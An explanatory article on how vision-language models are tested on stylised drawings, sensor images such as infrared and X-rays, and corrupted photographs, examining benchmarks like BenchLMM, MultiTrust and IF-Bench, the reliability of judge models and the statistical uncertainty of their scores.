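# Testing vision-language models on stylised images, sensor images and unusual text

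## When is an input out of distribution for a vision-language model?

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. It learns mostly from ordinary photographs and the text near them on web pages. Researchers have built benchmarks to test these models on other material, including cartoons, tattoos, thermal images, brain scans and questions in unusual prose. They usually call this material *out of distribution*, which means it differs from the model's training data in some stated respect, such as the drawing style or the sensor.

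*BenchLMM* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of this kind, tested GPT-4V, at the time OpenAI's main model for images, and the open model LLaVA-1.5. When asked how many forks were in a photograph, both models correctly answered two. When asked which prohibited objects were in an X-ray image from a luggage scanner, GPT-4V reported a gun and LLaVA-1.5 reported a knife and scissors, although the image contained no prohibited objects.

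Both models date from 2023, so their answers are weak evidence about current ones. The example is still useful because its cause is unclear. The models may have misread the shapes in the bag, or they may have largely guessed from the question, since asking about prohibited objects makes naming one a likely answer. An answer that is likely from the wording alone is called a language prior.

Pictures like these are routine in some places where people want to use the models, such as roads at night, airport security and radiology departments. A wrong answer there can mean a missed pedestrian, weapon or tumour, and a model may make such errors even if it scores well on photographs.

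### How an image becomes an answer

LLaVA has the easiest design to follow. Its first version, from *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), has three parts. The vision encoder, g, cuts the image X into small square patches and computes vectors that describe them, Z = g(X). A connecting layer multiplies these vectors by a matrix W, so that H = WZ, which gives them the same length as the language model's word vectors. The language model then processes the image vectors and the question as one sequence and generates its answer piece by piece.

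Later models have kept this basic design. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL places the image vectors among the word vectors in the language model's context. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same three parts, with a small two-layer network as the connector, which compresses each two-by-two block of image vectors into one. In all these designs the language model never receives the pixels, so it cannot recover a detail that the encoder has dropped.

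What the encoder keeps depends on how it learned. LLaVA took its encoder from CLIP, a model that Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained to match images with their captions. They collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and trained two encoders together, one for images and one for text, whose vectors live in the same space. Suppose a training batch holds three pairs: a dog, a bridge and a cake, each with its caption. There are nine ways to pair an image with a caption, of which three are right and six are wrong. Training pushes up the similarity of the right pairs and pushes down the similarity of the wrong ones. (The measure is cosine similarity, which is high when two vectors point in nearly the same direction.)

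For N pairs there are N² − N wrong pairings. Radford's team used batches of 32,768, which makes slightly more than a billion wrong pairings per batch. If s_ij is the similarity of image i and caption j, the loss for image i is

−log( exp(s_ii/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij/τ) ),

where τ is a number, also learned, that sets how sharply the loss separates close candidates. The same formula runs the other way, from each caption to the images, and the training averages the two.

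This objective rewards the encoder for keeping information that distinguishes one caption from another, and gives little reward for keeping anything else. Images of a dog and a bridge have different captions, but two luggage X-rays, one showing a gun and the other a hairdryer, may well have the same caption on the web, if they appear there at all. A CLIP encoder could plausibly give the two X-rays similar vectors.

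*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, describes two stages of training for LLaVA. In the first, the encoder and the language model stay frozen while the connector learns from image-caption pairs, until the language model can reproduce the captions from the image vectors. The second stage uses questions and answers about images, many of them written by GPT-4. Qwen2.5-VL instead trains all three parts together after initial CLIP-style training of the encoder.

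CLIP's encoder now has successors. Versions of SigLIP 2 take the top places in the comparison in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). Like CLIP, SigLIP 2 learned from images with text, and Qwen3-VL uses it. A few recent models have no vision encoder. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) names Gemma 4 12B Unified and Inkling, which pass lightly processed patches straight to the language model. A pretrained encoder also seems less essential than people assumed. In the experiments in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026), an encoder trained from scratch along with the language model did as well as a pretrained one, though models with no encoder did worse on visual understanding, even with as many parameters. So "CLIP has never seen this" can explain a model's errors only if the model uses CLIP's encoder.

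### Where an unfamiliar image causes an error

The encoder is the obvious suspect, but researchers have also caught the other two parts failing while the encoder did its job.

Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest experiment on the connector in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*. They trained a LLaVA-1.5 model with 7 billion parameters after deleting a few concepts, such as pizza and umbrella, from its paired images and texts. The encoder could already classify these things, because it came from an image classifier with a category for each of them, and the language model had already been trained on the words. The combined model still named the missing concept in only 21.5% of the test images, against 87.3% for a model trained on the full data. It described one pizza as a large, round pie with a crust, which suggests that the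 visual information reached the language model without the link to the word. The experiment probably overstates the problem for ordinary models, because the team deliberately picked an encoder that had never been trained on text, whereas a CLIP encoder starts with many such links.

The language model can also fail to use visual information it receives. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared open vision-language models with a direct readout of the same models' encoders, on tasks such as judging depth or finding the same point in two images. The full models did much worse, sometimes close to chance. Yet the visual information could still be read out throughout the network, and retraining the language model helped more than retraining the encoder or the connector. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) similarly reports that, in counting, the internal signal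 for the true count is poorly aligned with the signal that drives the answer, and that strengthening the count signal improves accuracy.

These studies used fairly ordinary pictures. An early comparison on unfamiliar ones, by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) in *On the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization of Multimodal Large Language Models*, supports the same conclusion. They trained a simple linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors and compared it with GPT-4V. The classifier reached 97% on a set of COVID chest X-rays and 84% on pictures of skin lesions, while GPT-4V reached 23.9% and 53%. They conclude that the vectors hold enough information and that the models lack a mapping from visual features to medical categories.

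I would not lean on that too hard. 

The classifier was trained on labelled images from the same datasets, while GPT-4V was given no examples. CLIP is also not GPT-4V's encoder, which OpenAI has not described. A trained classifier can pick up a scanner's quirks as easily as signs of disease. The comparison does show that CLIP's vectors differ between the classes, so the encoder kept at least some of the information in the images.

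### Two kinds of shift

Statisticians separate changes in how inputs look from changes in what there is to say about them. Let x be an input and y the right answer. A covariate shift, in the definition that *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives, is a case where

P_train(x) ≠ P_test(x), but P_train(y|x) = P_test(y|x).

The inputs have a new distribution, and the right answer for any given input stays the same. The stock example, which appears in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), is a model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. A semantic shift brings in new categories. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, define it as a test whose set of labels has no overlap with the training labels. (Usage varies, and some authors use the term for any change in the relation between inputs and answers.)

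A pencil sketch of a dog fits the first definition well. The lines look nothing like fur, but people would label both the sketch and a photograph "dog", which is not a new category. The fit still depends on the question, because "What colour is the dog?" can be answered from the photograph but perhaps not from the sketch.

An infrared street scene is harder to classify, because it depends on the question asked. If the question is whether a pedestrian is crossing, the scene is like the sketch, with a familiar category and an unfamiliar appearance. But Cai and colleagues also ask which thing in the scene is hottest. In a grey photograph, a bright patch on the road might be a puddle reflecting the sky, but in a thermal image it is something warm. The pixels could be identical while the right answer differs, which breaks the condition that P(y|x) stays the same. The condition can hold again if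 x includes the fact that the picture came from a thermal camera, but then the model has to know or work that out.

A brain scan can differ from a model's training data in more than appearance. Appearance is mostly what matters when the question is which organ the scan shows. Identifying a disease also involves categories that may be rare in the training data, and it requires medical knowledge that a person with perfect eyesight but no training would lack. A low score on disease questions can therefore have several causes, so it does not cleanly measure covariate shift.

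Missing knowledge can account for a large share of a model's errors even on ordinary photographs. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) asked four open models factual questions about plants and animals, such as where an insect is native to. When a model got one wrong, they checked whether it recognised the species, then asked again with the species named in the question. In 50.7 to 63.8% of all cases, depending on the model, it recognised the species but still failed when the question named it. In 6.4 to 26.4%, it failed to recognise the species. The questions were hard, because the team had removed every one that any of the models could answer without the image. But if missing facts can account for most errors on clear photographs, they could easily do so on brain scans.

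Zhang and colleagues' older results varied widely between types of image. Nine of the 14 models they tested, including GPT-4V, scored above 96% on PACS, a standard set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. On tissue slides with only two possible labels, the best model scored 56.8%, while guessing would score about 50%. Explaining the medical categories in the prompt made little difference for most models and lowered GPT-4V's average.

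### Training data that outsiders cannot check

Both definitions compare a test with the training data, which outsiders usually can't see. As Lin and colleagues point out, most leading models are either closed or released only as parameters, so nobody outside the company can check how many sketches or X-rays were in the training data.

CLIP's training set is so large that it probably includes some pictures in every common style. Radford and colleagues collected it with 500,000 search queries, taking up to 20,000 image-text pairs for each. The queries included every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia. It is therefore more realistic to ask how rare a style was in the training data than whether it was there at all. The formal definition is little help with this, because P_train(x) and P_test(x) differ for almost any two collections of images, including two collections of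 holiday photographs. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the near-perfect PACS scores reflected training on the same styles.

It is also hard to say when a category is new to a vision-language model. A traditional classifier has a fixed list of labels, so a new category is easy to identify, but a vision-language model can answer with any phrase, which leaves no list to check against. Lin's team therefore defines "out of distribution" by how strongly an object is tied to the scene and how typical it looks.

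A vision-language model often has separate training sets for the encoder, the language model, and the paired examples that teach the two to work together. In Gideoni and colleagues' model, the encoder and the language model had both learned about pizza, but the paired examples did not include it, and that was enough to cause failures. The same could happen with an infrared image. It is safest to say in what respect an input is out of distribution, as in "unlike ordinary colour photographs", which anyone can verify by looking at the test.

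### Measuring the drop

The simplest measure of how much a shift in inputs hurts performance is the robustness drop, which is the score on ordinary inputs minus the score on shifted inputs. On BenchLMM in 2023, GPT-4V scored 81.5 on photographs and an average of 62.6 on five artistic styles, a drop of 18.9 points. The 13-billion-parameter version of the original LLaVA went from 56.6 to 48.8, a drop of 7.8 points.

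LLaVA looks more robust by this measure, but GPT-4V still scored 13.8 points higher on the artistic images. A model that starts with a low score has less room to fall, so the drop is hard to interpret without both scores. The paintings in this test also depict different things from the photographs and come with different questions, so some of the drop may come from harder questions.

Corruption tests avoid that second problem because they start from an ordinary image and distort it. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) applies 49 kinds of distortion, including blur, noise, fog, compression and rotation. Forty-two come in three strengths and seven are either on or off, which makes 133 settings. The question and the expected answer stay fixed. The first version of the paper covered 11 open models, and the later conference version covers 15 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini.

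The distortions that look worst to people are often not the ones that lower models' scores most. On MMBench, a multiple-choice test of perception and reasoning, heavily darkening the image lowered scores by an average of 1.6 points across nine models. A mild glass blur, which scrambles pixels over short distances as frosted glass does, lowered them by 8.1. Saxena and colleagues suspect this is because the encoder processes images in patches, and darkening leaves the structure inside each patch intact while glass blur disturbs it. They did not test this directly.

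They also ran every model without the image. On MMBench, including the image raised scores by 46.7 points on average, and turning it upside down lowered them by 10.3 points, or about 22% of that gain. On MMMU-Pro, a harder test of university-level subjects, the image added only 11.9 points, so a drop of just 4.2 points from the same flip was a larger share of the gain, about 35%. A small drop can simply mean that the models were not using the image much.

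Colour inversion, which lowered MMBench scores by 10.1 points, can change the right answer to a question, and so can the flips. Inversion changes a car's colour, and a vertical flip changes which of two objects is higher, but the benchmark keeps the original answers. Some answers marked wrong may therefore be correct descriptions of the altered image.

Stylised and sensor images differ from corrupted photographs. Corruption removes or scrambles information in a picture the model could otherwise interpret. A cartoon has usually lost no information, because someone drew it that way, and an infrared image can contain information that a photograph of the same street at night lacks. Good results under blur and fog are therefore weak evidence that a model will do well on thermal images, where it has to interpret a new kind of signal.

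In a deliberate attack, someone searches for a change to the image, often one too small for people to notice, that makes a particular model give a wrong or forbidden answer. Corruption and style tests instead measure a model's average performance on images that were not chosen to fool it. A small average drop on those tests doesn't protect a model from attack, because an attacker needs only one image that works.

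## How are the benchmarks built and scored?

Much of the evidence on unfamiliar images comes from two benchmarks, BenchLMM (2023) and MultiTrust (2024). Both teams selected their images from older collections and used a language model to grade most of the answers. A language model that grades another model's free-text answer against a reference answer is called a judge model, and the accuracy of the scores depends on its grading.

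### Where the images come from

The stylised images in both benchmarks come from a collection that Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *COCO-O* to test object detectors, which are programs that draw a box around each object in an image and name it. They started from COCO, a standard set of photographs with labels for 80 everyday categories, such as dog and refrigerator. They searched the web for a style and a category together, as in "cartoon + dog". Most results showed one dog in the middle of the picture, which is easy to find, so they added searches such as "cartoon + dog + car". The finished collection has 6,782 images with 26,624 labelled boxes.

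The images fall into six groups, which the team ordered by how much detail the objects keep: weather (961 images), paintings (954), handmade objects (961), cartoons (1,996), tattoos (918) and sketches (992). The weather images are ordinary scenes in rain, snow or fog, and the handmade objects are real things such as origami and toys, so an average over all six groups doesn't measure artistic style alone.

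Mao's team also wanted to know whether a detector did better on these images than its score on photographs would suggest. They fitted a line to 11 older detectors and found a slope of 0.45, so each point on COCO was worth about half a point on COCO-O. They defined effective robustness as

ER = (score on COCO-O) − 0.45 × (score on COCO).

Two detectors, EfficientDet-D5 and GLIP-L, scored almost the same on COCO (51.2 and 51.4), but they scored 28.5 and 48.0 on COCO-O. The line predicts a COCO-O score of about 23 for both, so their effective robustness, the amount by which they exceed that prediction, is 5.4 and 24.9. GLIP-L was trained on a large number of image-text pairs, which may have included pictures in these styles.

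BenchLMM has about 2,300 image-question pairs in three groups of five styles each. The artistic group uses COCO-O without the weather images. The sensor group has infrared images, luggage X-rays, and medical X-rays, MRI scans and CT scans from SLAKE, a set of medical images with questions. The infrared images come from several collections, including LLVIP, which pairs thermal and ordinary pictures of dark streets. The application group covers aerial images (from DOTA), driving (BDD100K), defects in manufactured products (MVTec), household robots and a video game.

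BenchLMM's paintings and photographs differ in subject as well as style, so it helps that Cai and colleagues also had the image generator DALL-E 3 redraw their ordinary photographs in the five artistic styles, keeping the layout similar. Scores fell on the redrawn images too, though an image generator can change details that a question depends on.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MULTITRUST*, tested 21 models on 32 tasks covering truthfulness, safety, robustness, fairness and privacy. Three of the tasks use unfamiliar inputs:

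- **Stylised images.** The team took 600 images straight from COCO-O, 100 from each of the six groups, and labelled the most obvious object in each by hand. They then asked every model for a detailed description. They kept the request simple so that a model would not lose points for misunderstanding complicated instructions.
- **Sensor images.** The team reused 1,041 of BenchLMM's images with their questions, after dropping those with no standard answer. They kept all five sensor categories and added the aerial and driving images. They dropped the application group as a category because an application doesn't explain why an image is out of distribution. (A driving scene is usually an ordinary colour photograph.)
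- **Restyled text.** The model has to say whether a sentence in an unusual style is positive or negative, sometimes with an image alongside.

### Turning an answer into a score

MultiTrust scores the text task by searching each answer for a keyword. The model must answer with exactly "positive" or "negative". "Positive." can be marked correct, but "The reviewer loved it" is always marked wrong because it contains neither word. This method takes little computation and always gives the same answer the same score. However, it tests comprehension and instruction-following together, so a model can understand the sentence and still lose the point by ignoring the format.

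Descriptions of pictures need a more flexible scoring method, because "fridge" and "refrigerator" should both count. MultiTrust used GPT-4 to judge, yes or no, whether each description states that the labelled object is present. One test image is a line drawing of a refrigerator with a sad face and a power cord. The open model CogVLM described "a hand-drawn illustration of a refrigerator", which counts as correct. Claude 3 described the face and the cord accurately but called the object a desktop computer, which counts as wrong.

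The yes/no check covers only the main object, so a description that names the refrigerator would pass even if the kitchen around it were made up. GPT-4 also works from the text alone, so it can't detect when the hand-made label is debatable. High scores on this task show that a model can name the main object in a picture, but not that it understands the whole picture.

BenchLMM gives answers to its sensor questions a graded score, using ChatGPT to compare each answer with a reference. A sample item in Cai and colleagues' code shows a bottle and asks whether the object has a defect, with the answer to be given "using a single word or phrase". The reference answer is "Yes", but a model might instead write that the glass is broken at the rim, which is correct but shares no words with the reference.

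In early tests, MultiTrust found that BenchLMM's prompt led the judge to mark down correct answers that differed from the reference answer in wording or even capitalisation, because it asked how similar the two were. MultiTrust's new prompt gives the judge the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and asks for a score of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100. MultiTrust also replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 as the judge. A simple program first checks for identical answers, because the judge could give a score of zero when the reference answer and the model's answer were both "0".

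The new prompt doesn't define each grade. Suppose the reference is "a gun and a knife" and a model identifies only the gun. A score of 50 seems natural, but a stricter judge could give 25 and a more lenient one 75. An average of 55 on this scale doesn't mean that 55% of the answers were right.

### How well judge models agree with people

The MultiTrust team then tested the judges. They graded 20 answers per category by hand, for 13 models, and calculated the correlation between those grades and the automatic ones. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of grades rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. The averages over the 13 models were:

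| Prompt | GPT-3.5 as judge | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| BenchLMM's prompt | 0.622 | 0.752 |
| MultiTrust's prompt | 0.673 | 0.912 |

The new prompt alone added 0.051 and the better judge alone added 0.130, but together they added 0.290. GPT-3.5 apparently couldn't make much use of the better instructions.

BenchLMM's published scores come from the weakest combination. Its correlation of 0.622 means that the automatic grades account for only about 39% of the variation in the human ones (0.622² ≈ 0.39). Random errors would mostly cancel out when averaged over hundreds of answers, but a judge that was consistently too harsh would still lower the average.

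BenchLMM's grading seems harsher than MultiTrust's. The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 scored higher in MultiTrust in all seven shared categories, by 5.9 points on average. The size of the difference also varies between models. On driving images, LLaVA-1.5 scored 28.6 in BenchLMM and 29.0 in MultiTrust, while GPT-4V scored 35.8 and 54.0. GPT-4V's lead therefore grew from 7 points to 25 on largely the same images. Grading may not fully explain these differences, since MultiTrust dropped some images and OpenAI may have updated GPT-4V between the two tests.

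GPT-4V is also the model that the old judge graded least reliably, with a correlation of 0.373. The correlation was 0.475 for Claude 3 and 0.743 for LLaVA-NeXT. A plausible reason is that GPT-4V and Claude 3 write longer answers, which look less like a one-word reference. BenchLMM's published scores are probably too low for some models, and its comparisons between models that give short answers and models that give long ones are the least trustworthy. GPT-4V's 18.9-point drop from photographs to artistic images is also a rough figure, because it comes from the same method.

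Even a correlation of 0.912 doesn't show that a judge gives the same grades as humans, because correlation can't detect consistent harshness. A judge that graded every answer 20 points lower than humans did would still have a correlation of exactly 1 with the human grades. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) showed that this matters in practice by comparing 54 judge models with three human graders on 1,994 answers to text questions. Thirty-six of the judges reached the study's minimum correlation of 0.80, but nine of those failed a test of actual agreement. BenchLMM's original judge would have fallen below that minimum.

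Their measure of agreement was Cohen's kappa,

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e),

where P_o is how often two graders agree and P_e is how often they would agree by chance. Suppose a judge and a person each mark 80% of answers as right. By chance alone they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.69. In Han's data, pairs of human graders averaged 0.801, so a judge that scores about 0.8 there agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other.

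Newer judges do well on this stricter measure. *VISTAQA* (2026) compared three methods with human verdicts on 250 free-text answers about images. GPT-5.4 reached a kappa of 0.864, and Qwen2.5-14B, a much smaller open model, reached 0.840. Exact matching agreed with people 52% of the time but had a kappa of zero, the same as marking every answer wrong. In *Diagram-MMU* (2026), a test on scientific diagrams, the judge's kappa with the majority of three graduate students was 0.937, while the students' agreement with each other was 0.915. These tasks differ from reading an X-ray, but the results suggest that a carefully checked judge is no longer the main source of error when the answers are short and the references are clear.

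### What 100 images can show

Scores would be somewhat uncertain even with a perfect judge, because each test uses a limited number of images. For example, MultiTrust has 100 sketches, and a model that gets 90 of them right might have got 86 or 94 right on a different 100.

The standard formula, which Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) discuss in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, gives the standard error of a score p on N independent items as

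SE = √( p(1 − p) / N ).

For p = 0.9 and N = 100, the standard error is √(0.09 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, about 6 points, so the interval runs from about 84% to 96%.

That margin is slightly too narrow. In simulations with 100 items, Bowyer and colleagues found that such intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which for 90 out of 100 runs from about 83 to 94. It extends further below 90 than above it because scores cannot exceed 100.

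Comparing two models adds uncertainty. If both score around 90 on separate sets of 100 images, the margin of error on the difference is about 8 points. MultiTrust gives all models the same images, which reduces this margin because an image that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other. Suppose one model scores 92 and another 88, with seven images that only the first gets right and three that only the second gets right. The margin on the 4-point difference is then about 6 points, so the first model may not really be better.

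Many of the differences between models in MultiTrust's caption task fall within this margin. On sketches, 16 of the 21 models scored between 89 and 94, and their order within that range means very little. Averages over all six groups are more informative, because using 600 images reduces the margin for a score of 90 to about 2.4 points. These margins don't account for mistakes by the judge.

### A later design for infrared images

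Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025) avoided several of these problems in *IF-Bench*, a benchmark for infrared images, by using multiple-choice questions. They drew 100 images at random from each of 23 infrared datasets and removed small or poor-quality ones, which left 1,166. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a large open vision-language model, wrote most of the questions, up to four per image. Human reviewers then checked them in two rounds, the second with specialists in infrared imaging. The reviewers removed questions that couldn't be answered from the image, rewrote ambiguous ones and corrected wrong answers. The final set has 680 of the original 4,628 questions, on 499 images.

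The team discarded a lot of material, which suggests that questions written by a model need this kind of checking, although they also removed questions for being too easy or repetitive. Qwen2.5-VL-72B is also one of the models tested, and the questions it generated may still be biased towards what it recognises best.

Models often favour an option because of its position, for example because it comes first. IF-Bench therefore puts each question to the model four times, rotating the options so that the right answer appears once in each position. It does this in both English and Chinese, for eight runs per question, and averages the results.

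IF-Bench takes its rotation of answer options from *MMBench* (2023) but averages the results, whereas MMBench gives credit only if a model is right in every rotation. A model that knows half the answers and picks option A for the rest would score 62.5% with averaging, because it is right in a quarter of the rotations on the questions it doesn't know, but 50% under MMBench's stricter rule. IF-Bench scores therefore include some credit for guessing, and a score of 25% is no better than chance. The choice of rule seems to matter less for rankings. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) found that models came out in broadly the same order with the strict rule as with no rotation.

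IF-Bench's scoring still uses a language model, but only when a program finds that the response doesn't exactly match the correct option. A small Qwen3 model then extracts the chosen option from the response, and the program compares it with the answer. Extracting an option is much easier than deciding whether a free-text description of an X-ray should score 50 or 75.

The options also make the task easier than it is in real use. Someone who shows a model a thermal image of a building usually has no list of four possible faults, and a model that reasons well can work out the answer from the wording of such a list. *VisualNeedle* (2026), a test of finding small details in crowded pictures, keeps free-text answers. It grades them by exact matching first and then with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is given the image and the reference answer. Three people audited 1,800 of its grades and agreed with more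 than 95% of them in each of six model runs.

Running each question eight times removes much of the luck in how a model answers it, but doesn't remove the uncertainty from using only a sample of 680 of the questions one could ask about infrared images. If the questions are treated as independent, a model that scores 80% has a margin of error of about 3 points. The questions cover ten skills, such as counting objects and comparing temperatures, so each skill has an average of 68 questions and, at that score, a margin of more than 9 points.

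## How well do models understand drawings, paintings and tattoos?

BenchLMM and MultiTrust both took their stylised images from COCO-O, but their results are far apart. On BenchLMM in 2023, GPT-4V's score fell from 81.5 on photographs to 62.6 on stylised images. In MultiTrust a year later, GPT-4V named the main object in 94.2% of such images. The open models show a similar gap:

| Model | BenchLMM, photographs | BenchLMM, stylised | MultiTrust, main object named |
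|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 81.5 | 62.6 | 94.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 74.6 | 59.3 | 89.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 71.2 | 53.0 | 89.7 |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 56.9 | 40.0 | 86.3 |

MultiTrust's average includes the weather images, but they make little difference. Without them GPT-4V gets 94.4 and LLaVA-1.5-13B gets 89.2.

### Why the two scores differ

Most of the gap between the BenchLMM and MultiTrust results probably comes from the difference in tasks. One BenchLMM question is how many elephants a painting shows. There are seven, but GPT-4V and LLaVA-1.5 both answered five, which Cai and colleagues present as a typical mistake. MultiTrust checks only whether a description mentions the main object, so a description that mentioned five elephants would pass.

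BenchLMM's harsher grading also contributes. It seems to have lowered LLaVA-1.5-13B's score by about 6 points in the categories that the two benchmarks share. A similar effect on stylised images would explain about a fifth of that model's 30-point gap, and perhaps more of GPT-4V's. But harsh grading can't easily explain the drop from photographs to stylised images within BenchLMM, because the same judge graded both.

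MultiTrust can't show a fall at all, because its description task has no ordinary photographs. GPT-4V might have named the main object in 95% of them or in 100%. The closest substitute is the weather group, because its scenes are otherwise ordinary. Averaged over the 21 models, Zhang and colleagues report 89.9% for weather, 90.1% for sketches, 91.1% for cartoons and 92.2% for paintings. Naming the main object was therefore no harder in a painting than in a picture of a foggy street. (The comparison is rough, because fog hides things and the groups contain different objects.)

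The two results are compatible. Models of that period could usually tell that a painting showed elephants, but they answered questions about such pictures less accurately than questions about photographs. Zhang and colleagues attribute the high scores partly to testing only the main subject, and partly to vision encoders derived from CLIP, which may have learned from many pictures in these styles.

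### Which styles are hardest

In MultiTrust, the models averaged 81.8% on handmade objects and 85.4% on tattoos. Claude 3 scored only 74% on handmade objects and 71% on tattoos, while GPT-4V scored 95% and 89%, so most of the pictures contained enough information to name the object. CogVLM recognised a crocheted yellow aeroplane that Claude 3 described as a stuffed goldfish. Zhang and colleagues observe that Claude 3 described shapes and colours at length but was less accurate about what the object was.

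Average scores across BenchLMM's ten models differ little between styles, ranging from 47.5 on handmade objects to 52.1 on sketches. Tattoos average 48.5, although they were GPT-4V's best style, at 68.3. With 100 images per style and an unreliable judge, these differences are too small to rank the styles. However, handmade objects come last in both benchmarks, which is some evidence that they are the hardest.

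Cai and colleagues also found that models can rank differently on photographs and stylised images. The larger version of the open model InstructBLIP, with 13 billion parameters, scored 72.7 on photographs, slightly below the smaller version's 73.9. On stylised images, the larger version scored 58.9 and the smaller one 55.3. The researchers conclude that a better score on photographs doesn't guarantee a better score on other styles.

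The conclusion is probably right, but this example is weak. A 1.2-point difference on photographs could easily be luck. So could 3.6 points on 500 stylised images, where the margin of error on a difference is up to about 6 points. A much stronger example from the same results is MiniGPT4-v2-7B, which scored 66.4 on photographs against 56.6 for the original LLaVA-13B, but 35.5 against 48.8 on stylised images. Its 9.8-point lead became a 13.3-point deficit, a change too large to put down to the choice of images. The two models have different encoders, language models and training data, so the scores aren't enough to identify the cause.

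### Redrawing the photographs

Harder questions could still explain BenchLMM's drop, since counting seven elephants is harder than counting two forks in any style. The photographs that DALL-E 3 redrew serve as a control for this. Cai and colleagues tested two models on them:

| Images | LLaVA-1.5-13B | InstructBLIP-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 74.6 | 72.7 |
| Redrawn as cartoons | 62.1 | 69.3 |
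| Redrawn as handmade objects | 61.1 | 70.8 |
| Redrawn as paintings | 52.4 | 61.3 |
| Redrawn as sketches | 68.8 | 53.8 |
| Redrawn as tattoos | 41.2 | 65.0 |
| Average of the redrawn images | 57.1 | 64.0 |

LLaVA-1.5 lost 17.5 points on the redrawn images, slightly more than the 15.3 it lost on the COCO-O images, so harder questions probably don't explain its drop on COCO-O. InstructBLIP lost 8.7 points on the redrawn images and 13.8 on the COCO-O images, so harder questions might account for about a third of its drop on COCO-O.

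DALL-E 3 may also have changed details that matter, such as the number of forks, but the scores give a rough limit on this effect. If redrawing had changed the right answer to many of the tattoo questions, both models should have lost a lot of points on them. LLaVA-1.5 lost 33.4 points, but InstructBLIP lost only 7.7. On sketches, LLaVA-1.5 lost 5.8 and InstructBLIP lost 18.9. If changed content lowered both models' scores by about the same amount, that amount can't be more than the smaller of the two losses in each style, which averages about 6 points. Style would then account for at least 11 points of LLaVA-1.5's average drop, but possibly less than 3 points of InstructBLIP's.

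The assumption could fail, for example if one model was guessing from the question and so did no worse when the picture changed. Still, the control is decent evidence that style alone hurt LLaVA-1.5. It is much weaker evidence for InstructBLIP, and Cai and colleagues didn't run it on GPT-4V. The control would be more convincing if people checked every redrawn picture against its question.

### Yes-or-no questions

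Tu, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Unicorns Are in This Image?*, put simpler questions to 20 open models and, on selected hard cases, to GPT-4V. Their Sketchy-VQA test uses objects drawn in a few simple lines. They took the 50 object names most common in English, such as "cup" and "dog", and picked 40 sketches of each. The 2,000 sketches come with 4,000 questions, each asking whether a certain object is in the picture. A harder version uses the 50 least common names, including "boomerang" and "trombone".

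They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision P (the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right) with recall R (the share of the objects present to which it says "yes"):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The best F1 on the task was below 70%, and the rarer objects lowered scores by a further 4.4 points on average.

Each sketch has two questions, which suggests that "yes" is the right answer half the time. If so, a model that always says "yes" without looking at the sketch has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 67%. Even the best result would then be little better than that.

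In MultiTrust, by contrast, models named the main object in 90.1% of sketches. The drawings may be part of the reason, because a web search for "sketch + dog" probably finds pictures that are more finished than those in Sketchy-VQA. Sketchy-VQA also penalises models for saying "yes" too readily, by asking about objects that aren't there, whereas MultiTrust has no penalty for inventing objects.

OODCV-VQA, from the same team, tests models on pictures of everyday objects in odd poses, shapes, textures, weather or surroundings. It has 1,400 yes-or-no questions and 2,844 counting questions. The yes-or-no scores can be misleading because the right answer is always "yes", so a model that answered "yes" every time would score 100%. Nearly all the models apart from MiniGPT-4 scored above 95% on these questions, and Tu and colleagues concluded that models cope well with unfamiliar images.

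In a variant of the test, the team added a condition to each question that changed the right answer from "yes" to "no", for example by asking whether there would be a car in the image after someone had removed it. PandaGPT's accuracy fell from 100% to 2.1% and Fuyu's from 98.4% to 2.0%, apparently because both models answered "yes" to almost every question.

The counting questions are more informative, because the answers range from zero to five. Qwen-VL-Chat scored highest among the open models, with 65.6%, and LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 56.8%. Always answering "zero" would score 31.6%, slightly more than PandaGPT and Fuyu scored. The set includes some ordinary pictures for comparison, but the main results pool them with the unusual ones and so don't show how much the unusual features lower the scores.

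### Newer tests on sketches

Guessing without looking remains a problem in newer work. *What Sketches Tell Us about LVLMs* (Utintu, Bourouis and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models a sketch, the object's name and a shuffled list of its parts, and asked them to put the parts in the order in which someone had drawn them. One measure, on a scale from 0 to 1, was the length of the longest sequence of parts that the model's order shared with the human order. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.89, GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both scored 0.85, and the much older LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 0.66.

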